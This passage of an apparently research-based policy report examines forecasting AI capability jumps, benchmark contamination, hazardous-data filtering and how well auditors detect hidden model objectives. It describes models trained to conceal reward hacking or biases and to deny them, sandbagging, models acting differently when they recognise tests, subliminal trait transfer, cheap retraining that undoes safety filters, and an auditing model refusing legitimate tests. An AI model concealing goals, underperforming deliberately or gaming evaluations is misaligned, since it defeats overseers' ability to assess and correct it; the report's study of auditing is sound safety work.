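A forecast is little help if nobody tests the model until it is finished, so the first company safety policies tied tests to effective compute. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It also aimed to set its warning thresholds a sixfold increase below the dangerous level, so that a model could not reach that level between tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning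 progress.

Ho and colleagues' average for k gives a rough length for these intervals. A fourfold increase in effective compute adds about 0.168 × ln 4 = 0.23 units of capability, equal to five months of progress at the 2025 rate. A twofold increase equals two and a half months, and a sixfold increase equals six or seven. By this estimate, a company that followed the fourfold rule would have tested a little more than twice a year, although the uncertainty about k applies here too.

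Such rules are hard to apply in practice because a company can measure raw compute during a run but has to estimate the efficiency gain. For pretraining, it can reasonably do this by working out how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same prediction error. Reinforcement learning has no equally simple measure, since each set of tasks and rewards improves different abilities. If the company instead estimates the gain from test scores, it has to test the model to find out whether a test is due.

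The companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold figure but used it to decide when a model was different enough to need a full assessment. It also replaced the three-month limit with six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. It now publishes periodic risk reports and has the threshold for the pace of progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework ties tests to new frontier models and to updates with unexpectedly large gains. That makes some sense, but a company can only notice an unexpected gain if it has already forecast and measured the model's performance. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice choose their own test points in advance.

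A rule based on several triggers would probably work better than any one of them: a set amount of compute during pretraining, a time limit, and the start and end of each major stage of later training. Small automated tests take little enough effort to run at every trigger. The company could save more demanding tests, such as weeks of expert attempts to misuse the model, for when an automated test result was above its interval.

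### Which abilities can be forecast?

Forecasts of general capability have been fairly accurate. Individual abilities are harder to forecast, and researchers have argued for years about why. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The paper called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' scores.

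Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often looked sudden because of how the tasks were scored. If a task has ten steps and one wrong step means failure, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task in 0.5^10, or 0.1%, of attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. Smooth improvement at each step can therefore look like a jump in the final score. When the researchers gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps became gradual curves.

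Forecasters can therefore track the steps instead of the final result. For misuse, however, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters, because a ten-step attack on a computer network either works or fails. That score can still go from negligible to substantial between two models. A company that records only whether the attack succeeded will get little warning of such a jump, so it should also record how far each attempt got.

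Later work has had some success at forecasting these transitions. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task they could not yet do. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at smaller sizes than ordinary ones, and the researchers used this shift to predict when ordinary models would start to succeed. In some cases they could predict this for models trained with up to four times as much compute. The technique requires several models of different sizes and permission to train them, so it suits developers better than outside testers.

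Ho and colleagues could also predict results on single benchmarks fairly well from a model's general capability. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounted for about 81% of the variation. The exceptions suggest specialisation, as when Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. If a developer concentrates its later training on one skill, a forecast from the general trend will be too low for that skill. An investigator would find evidence of that concentration in the records of the later training.

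### Gains that compute thresholds miss

Reasoning models are the clearest case of a trend that changed without warning. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made at the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI released the first of these models, would have been slightly too low for the following year. They chose that date because it was the least favourable one, and the error was still modest. All the models that set records after that date were reasoning models. A forecaster could not have seen from earlier scores or training compute that the trend was about to steepen, but might have seen it in records of OpenAI's experiments with reinforcement learning.

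Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming problems. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in their recent training. A real change could also have gone undetected, because Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

Inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, is even harder to capture with a threshold on training. ARC Prize ran the same finished model, Astra, at different levels of reasoning effort. On the Standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum, with identical training compute each time. More reasoning did not always raise the score, since Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, twice its score at low effort. Spending isn't a reliable measure of capability either, because the maximum setting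 scored highest but cost the least, about $26,000.

Anyone comparing two models has to use the same reasoning effort for both, or better, test both at several levels. Otherwise a company could appear to have made a capability jump by releasing an old model with a higher reasoning limit, or appear not to have made one by testing a new model at low effort.

Tests also stop measuring improvement when scores approach the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at every level of effort, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish no reasoning from a great deal of it. A much stronger successor would get nearly the same score. METR has had a related problem with its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. In June 2026 it published three estimates for GPT-5.6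 Sol but did not consider them robust, so it is unclear whether the model was on trend.

Combining tests helps, because a harder benchmark can still distinguish models that score near the maximum on an easier one. It doesn't help at the very top of the scale, where the newest models are and where a regulator most needs a precise measurement. Ho and colleagues note that almost all models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, which makes the estimates of those benchmarks' difficulty uncertain and probably too high.

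### What outsiders can detect without the records

Anyone can fit a trend to published scores, and Epoch's work shows that this is enough to detect a large jump in a released model or a lasting change of pace. Epoch found that the best score on its index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024. Outsiders can also retest old models under new conditions, which can reveal misleading comparisons between harnesses. None of this requires the company's cooperation beyond ordinary access to the model.

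Outsiders are mainly limited by seeing only what companies release. The Indian Express reports that METR examined three recent unreleased models at Anthropic, whose training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate, but that this argument no longer worked once the internal models were included. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 system card, before METR estimated 1.9 times using the newer internal data.

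An outsider's delay in detecting a capability jump is the time the company takes to release the model, plus the months it takes to distinguish a change in the pace of progress from noise. During that time, the company may already be using the stronger model to build the next one.

Outsiders can rarely tell what caused a gain in capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". To find out how much each contributed to the higher ARC-AGI-3 score, an investigator would need scores from checkpoints between training stages and a list of the tasks OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, including any that resembled the benchmark's puzzle games.

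## Experiments on how training data changes capabilities and test scores

A list of training tasks is useful to an investigator because a developer can raise a model's score a great deal by training it on thousands of questions similar to those on a test. This differs from contamination, in which the model has seen the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call training on similar questions "training on the test task". They don't consider it cheating, but they show that it can make a new model look much more capable than an old one when the main difference is this training.

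### How much of the newer models' lead was practice

The team tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GSM8K has mathematics problems that take several steps. They compared models from before and after November 2023, because around then developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and answers to the pretraining data. To compare models at equal training compute, they fitted this equation:

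score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the pretraining compute, α is how fast scores rise with compute, and c is the point on the log scale where models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at the same compute. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. Most of the change came from the older models, some of which had been guessing before the fine-tuning. Models with more compute still scored clearly higher, so the fine-tuning had not simply pushed every model to the maximum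 score.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When the team gave practice to copies of the older models, the copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, which is similar to the newer models' lead. The team also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Normally a model rates each possible answer separately, and in that format the newer models had no significant lead. When the team listed the options together, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. If they had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats, so they had apparently become better at multiple choice instead.

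AI could have kept improving after 2023 despite these results, because the comparison holds compute fixed while developers have kept using more of it. The study also predates the reasoning models. Training on a task produces a real gain on that task, so a model trained to break into networks is more dangerous than one that was not, even if it is no more capable in general. But it is a mistake to treat a higher score as evidence of broad improvement without knowing what the model was trained on.

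The experiment is also relevant to the dispute over emergent abilities. Without practice, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 23 times less compute, and their scores rose more smoothly as compute increased. A sudden rise on a benchmark can therefore occur when models learn its format. Giving partial credit did not remove the jump on MMLU, so the scoring method cannot fully explain it.

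*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that adding more MMLU questions to a small model's training data improved its results in much the same way as making the model larger. The small models' results also depended heavily on their random starting values. With the same data, some runs scored near 0% and others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A forecast based on one run of a small model could be badly wrong, so developers should record how many runs they did and how much the results varied.

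### The same question for reasoning models

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) examines models that other teams had fine-tuned to improve their mathematical reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the original. Wang and Heckel gave all the models two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first used a single question with a known answer. The second used the benchmark questions without their answers and rewarded each model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. After this training, the gap almost disappeared.

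To check whether the models had merely adapted to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. The models scored nearly the same on both halves.

The researchers conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the task. This may go too far, because the practice they gave the original model was itself reinforcement learning and could have taught it what the fine-tuned versions had already learned. But if one labelled question and some unlabelled ones can produce most of a 27-point gain, the gain is weak evidence of a capability jump. The result may not apply to the largest models, since the main comparisons used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

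One fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead after all the models had trained for the test. Its developer had trained it on the outputs of a much stronger model, which probably gave it abilities that training for the test could not. An investigator who knew the source of that data would have had good reason to take the model's higher score more seriously.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

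Ordinary contamination also remains a problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public Python projects. The model has to fix the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark, and explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) why it stopped reporting scores on it.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not specify.

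Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure genuine progress.

Some models passed tests that seemed almost impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 such problems. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning text showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. Memorization may not explain all 31 successes, but together they add 6.2 percentage points to its score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

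OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, which indicates that their training data included those problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification code. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed some, so a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

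The audit doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had seen, so nobody can use it to calculate a corrected score. The method also finds only text that a model can be prompted to reproduce. A developer can avoid that problem by searching the training data directly, as OpenAI did for the exams it used to test GPT-4.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found much less contamination. But *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tasks had tests that accepted incomplete solutions, while others had tests that rejected correct ones.

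The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if models had failed all the broken tasks at first and passed them all later, those tasks would account for only 30 of the 57 points. The other 27 would have to come from sound tasks, so much of the improvement was probably real, although its exact size is uncertain.

### Checking for overlap

Developers can check their training tasks for overlap with test items before they report a score. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about five million possible pairs. The team looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with a similar meaning. A search for identical text alone can miss paraphrased questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes.

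*BAITBENCH* describes how a developer can gradually fit a model to a benchmark without ever training on its questions, by repeatedly testing models on the benchmark and keeping whichever changes raise the score. Even a perfect comparison of the training data with the benchmark's questions would miss this. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data partly through extensive experiments on benchmarks. A record should therefore list the benchmarks a developer used to choose its data, and an investigator should prefer tests that are not on that list.

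### Removing hazardous knowledge before training

Data can also change what a model really knows. The clearest evidence comes from training the same model with and without certain material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to remove biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon, and measured that knowledge with questions about related but fairly harmless facts.

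The team used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents. Their stronger filter then removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter stage afterwards. A weaker version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the later stage, and removed 4.96% of all the documents in that stage.

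When O'Brien and colleagues had their models rate each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance on the hazardous topics, with no noticeable loss of general ability. The filtered models also scored lower than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, but that format was less reliable. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team had trained its models only until they scored about 50%, so an investigator could easily have mistaken test-taking tricks for knowledge. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

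The researchers also fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. They found these models more than ten times as resistant to the retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the amount of text used in the original training.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard by retraining on this scale would cost less than $100 in computing time, assuming an attacker already has suitable data and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the greater obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to create. A record of pretraining filters isn't enough for an auditor, because the developer could put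 the knowledge back in a short later training stage, deliberately or by accident.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information from other sources. The filtered models did well on hazardous questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so a model with web search might be able to help with something its training data never covered. Filtering doesn't reliably remove general tendencies either, such as producing toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works better for precise facts because these come from a small share of the documents.

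### The same compute with different data

Maiwald and colleagues also tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They trained protein models ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test measured how well the models ranked the effects of mutations, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relationship. From the smallest size to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved by almost the same amount.

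Someone who knew only the models' sizes and compute would have forecast the same gain on viral proteins for both. With the data record, they could have explained the difference. However, most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, and fine-tuning the largest model on the removed proteins restored its performance for no more than about $80.

A list of the training data is not always enough to predict what a model can do either, so the record also has to include how the developer used the data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on filtered data and also repeatedly adjusted them to make worse predictions on medical text. At one billion parameters, a model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone.

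### Effects that a data record can miss

Some changes are hard to find even with access to the complete training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be absent from their data.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, then fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in a similar way. The effect generally failed to appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers did not encode the trait in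 a form that every model could learn.

An auditor could inspect every line of such a dataset and find nothing wrong. If the documentation named the model that generated the data and the base model it came from, the auditor would at least know where to look. This experiment tested preferences and behavior, so it is not evidence that a model could learn a difficult skill like hacking from lists of numbers.

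Other experiments have shown that a very small number of planted documents can change a large model's behavior. Summaries and random samples of the training data would probably miss these documents.

### What a useful record should contain

The experiments suggest that developers should record six things for every training stage. The table compares these six things with the European Commission's template for the public training-data summary.

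| What to record | What an investigator could learn | What the EU template requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and versions of crawls and datasets | Whether test questions or answers were already online when the developer collected the data | The months of the provider's own crawling, and names and links for large public datasets, but not always exact versions |
| Filters, and how much they removed | Which knowledge the model is likely to lack | A general description of how the provider removed illegal content, but not how it selected data to improve capabilities |
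| The share of each source | Whether a new mix of data could explain a gain | Only a broad size range for each type of data, such as text or images |
| Synthetic data and the model that made them | Whether abilities or traits could have come from another model | The names of models on the market, and information about any others |
| Training tasks, amount of practice and scoring rules | Whether the model had practised for the test | No list of tasks or scoring rules |
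| Overlap with tests, and benchmarks used to choose data | Which scores to correct or discount | Nothing |

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, but the bug fixes in it were already public. A model whose training data ended in July 2024 could still have seen the answers. An investigator would have to compare the crawl dates with the date of each fix.

The template does best on synthetic data. It covers the provider's own unreleased models as well as those on the market, so it could reveal that a model was trained on a stronger model's output. But it does not cover how much synthetic data each model produced, or which base model an unreleased one was built on. It also excludes cases where a provider used AI only to clean or enrich existing data.

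Most of the gaps are deliberate, because the European Commission wrote the template mainly to help people exercise their legal rights and chose to protect the details of data selection and model training as trade secrets. The confidential technical file gives more detail on selection and filtering, but it is not required to include a check for overlap between training data and tests either. The AI Office could ask for one when it needs to judge whether a provider's evaluations are adequate, but the check may be impossible by then if the developer has not kept the exact versions of the data and tests.

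## Experiments on what auditors find with different access

Training records help an auditor only if the company shares them. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators in January 2026 rarely or never received a model's training data, its internals or even basic documents on how the company had trained it. Most could only send the model questions and read its answers, and they seldom got access more than a few weeks before release.

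An auditor can have five main kinds of access:

- Querying the model, known as black-box access. The auditor sends inputs and studies the outputs. This can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt might have brought it out. With "gray-box" access, the auditor also sees part of the model's workings, such as its reasoning text.
- Seeing the model's internals, known as white-box access. The auditor can examine the parameters and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a text.
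- Fine-tuning the model. This can remove refusals or bring out an ability that prompts did not.
- Reading the training data and records. An auditor who wants to know why a model improved needs these most.
- Interviewing staff. Documents describe what a company's procedures are supposed to be, and staff can explain what people really did.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, prioritizes interviews. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes him as saying that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. Chiodo is exaggerating, but an auditor could spend weeks on training logs that an engineer could explain in an hour.

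Even simple querying often goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues report that companies have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, severely limited the number of requests, and substituted weaker versions without notice when their servers were busy. An auditor who unknowingly tested a weaker version could miss a jump in capability.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which differ in how much the auditor can check rather than take on trust. The costs and dates below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

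| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Query access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's workings; samples of logs and training data; compute records; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not deliberately deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
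| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their internals; training data; detailed logs; continuous monitoring; any relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

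Suppose a company has secretly trained a second, much stronger model for its own use. An auditor at level 1 would learn nothing about it. At level 2, the auditor would see some compute records, but according to the paper, these would probably not reveal an undisclosed training run. At level 3, the auditor could compare the chips' total use with the declared runs and would probably find a large undeclared run. Level 4 is meant to reveal even fairly small runs that a company is actively trying to hide.

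The auditor at level 1 could be right about the public model and still give readers the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company's work as if it represented the whole.

The paper called level 1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for all developers of leading models, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible. METR's later work at Anthropic, which included access to company records and staff, was closer to level 2 than to level 1.

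These levels are informed judgments about what each kind of access should reveal, rather than measured detection rates. To measure detection rates, researchers have to hide something in a model and see who finds it.

### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring rule instead of doing the task well. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams of people investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it, according to the summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

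Marks and colleagues introduced the technique of having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it when it writes as someone else. For much the same reason, they also gave the model plain text to continue, without the usual conversation format.

The experiment showed that skilled people can sometimes find an objective that a model has been trained to hide, but four teams are too few to estimate precisely how often they would succeed. Three of the four succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 99% for the true success rate. All four teams also studied the same model, so adding more teams would not have shown whether other objectives are harder to find. Unlike the teams in this kind of game, a real auditor may have nothing to find and has to decide when to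 stop looking.

A second game was about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This is closer to detecting a capability jump, because a sandbagging model could hide one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team examine ten models. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging ones. Several other techniques looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that these results are therefore weak evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game.

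People who have learned the answer can't play the same game again, which makes it hard to collect a large sample.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

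The team produced four versions of the model for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model not to confess to it. Some models learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. To discourage confessions, the team trained some models only on evasive answers, and trained others on evasive answers while also penalising answers that confessed.

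The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It questioned the target, wrote 25,000 tokens of its own and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a run as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. They did 16 runs for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or about 11,600 in total. These are the average success rates for some of the sets:

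| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and plain text for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, and messages the target wrote as the user, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, and forced openings to the target's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
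| Chat, and changes to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that used the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and evasive answers, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models that had also been penalised for confessing.

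Auditors may still need deeper access. The best prompting tools needed control over the exact text the model received, which an ordinary chat window does not provide. Tools for reading a model's internals are still fairly crude. None of the 13 sets included the target's training data, so the benchmark does not measure how much an auditor would gain from seeing it.

How a model was trained mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had been trained on example conversations and penalised for confessing. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and the best beat it by only 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a future leading model.

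### Where the tools failed

Plain-text continuation was a good tool, but the agent didn't try it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Sometimes the agent forced the target to begin an answer with words the target would probably have produced anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Petri uses one AI model to invent scenarios that might provoke bad behaviour in another, and its standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found models that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found the models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the transcripts and asked fewer questions of its own. The honesty tool was worse because it often made models admit to faults they did not have.

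The agent also misread good evidence. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for examining a model's internals, breaks the model's activations into features that people can label. In a model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent still asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the faking.

The same tool worked much better on a model biased against AI regulation. It raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because the features it found led the agent to ask about AI policy. Access to internals can help, but the auditor still has to use what the tool finds to ask the right questions.

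These results may overstate how well real audits would work. The researchers added each behaviour in a short, narrow stage of training, which can leave traces that are easier to find than those of a tendency that developed gradually. The results may also be too pessimistic, since a stronger agent or a human expert might have used the tools better.

### The same model with a different auditor

An auditing tool can also give very different results for the same model depending on its setup. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Petri on four combinations of auditing model and target model, usually with 20 runs for each combination and condition. Three other models scored the target's behaviour from 1 to 10.

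Giving the auditing model a real codebase to draw on lowered the average reward-hacking score in two of the four combinations, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. In the other two, scores were near the minimum with or without the codebase. Giving the auditing model transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark instead raised scores in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of this rise, which suggests that the auditing model had mainly learned from the transcripts what kind of trap to set.

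The target model had not changed. If one auditor had used the codebase in March and another had used the transcripts in June, readers might have concluded that the company had released a far less trustworthy model. But neither resource consistently changed the scores for the other two behaviours, and the transcripts had no effect when the researchers framed reward hacking differently. Still, an audit report should include the instructions and materials the auditing model received, just as a benchmark score needs a description of the harness.

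Automated audits can also fail because the auditing model refuses to run a test. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two auditing models, refused some of the tests of harmful behaviour because its safeguards treated the request as a possible cybersecurity risk.

### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and some can deliberately underperform. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same but varied who the model appeared to be talking to. According to Krywko, the average effect was small, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning text that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did so visibly.

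In an extreme version of this from AuditBench, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and tools for examining the model's internals didn't help. But when the agent made the model write users' messages, the model repeatedly wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

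If a model can recognize that it is being tested, an auditor who can only query it learns much less from good results than from bad ones. Breaking into a test network shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may be unable to do it or may be holding back, and the score is the same either way. An auditor with earlier checkpoints could at least notice a score far below the forecast and investigate. Fine-tuning might also bring out the missing ability, but this isn't guaranteed.

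More realistic tests should help, and one way to make tests more realistic is to give the auditing model a real codebase. In Slater and colleagues' experiments, most realism ratings were already high without the codebase, which left little room for improvement, but ratings rose clearly with it in the two sets of tests that had started lowest. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, described the broader problem that it is very difficult to ensure results reveal much beyond the particular settings evaluators have tested.

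Chiodo proposes sampling what the model does when it has no reason to suspect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this does not let anyone anticipate new problems. His objection is strong if the sample comes from customers' use after release, but weaker if it comes from internal deployment, because an auditor could read the logs of staff use before release.

### Checking what a model was trained on

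An auditor who receives a list of training data still has to verify it. Retraining the model on the same data would be a good check, but would cost about as much as the original run.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a model. They proposed two checks. In the first, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so that it can't pick a convenient one later. In the second, the verifier tests whether a given item was in the training data by looking for a temporary effect of training, in which a model fits recently seen data unusually well.

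These checks caught many kinds of cheating in the paper's experiments. But *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) says they are weak at detecting data the developer did not declare, because a model can show all the expected signs of having seen the declared data and have seen other data too. That is a serious weakness for an investigator, who may well be looking for undeclared test questions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says the method does not apply when the data are not fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts during training.

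Liu and Sharma's alternative is to record evidence during training:

1. The developer registers the starting state of the model and the training procedure.
2. At every update, software stores a short fingerprint of the parameters before and after, together with a fingerprint of the data used. It links each record to the previous one, so changing an old record breaks the chain.
3. The software repeats a random sample of the updates and checks that it gets the same result.
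4. The verifier checks the chain and confirms that the finished model matches it. The verifier can then check whether a particular piece of text was in the training data.

The sampling in step 3 reduces the computation needed but can miss small falsifications. In a simplified case where the software repeats 1% of updates, a single false update has a 99% chance of escaping the check. A developer who falsified 300 updates would escape it only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The check therefore protects fairly well against a large amount of undeclared data, but less well against a few planted documents that fit into one or two updates.

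Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, it took up to 19% more time and 11% more memory. A 19% time overhead would add more than eight days to a pretraining run of about 44 days, like that of the larger Olmo 3, but nobody has yet shown that the figure holds at that scale.

The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines in a deliberately obscured form. This assumption is doubtful for a large AI company with a strong motive to cheat.

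### Proof without disclosure

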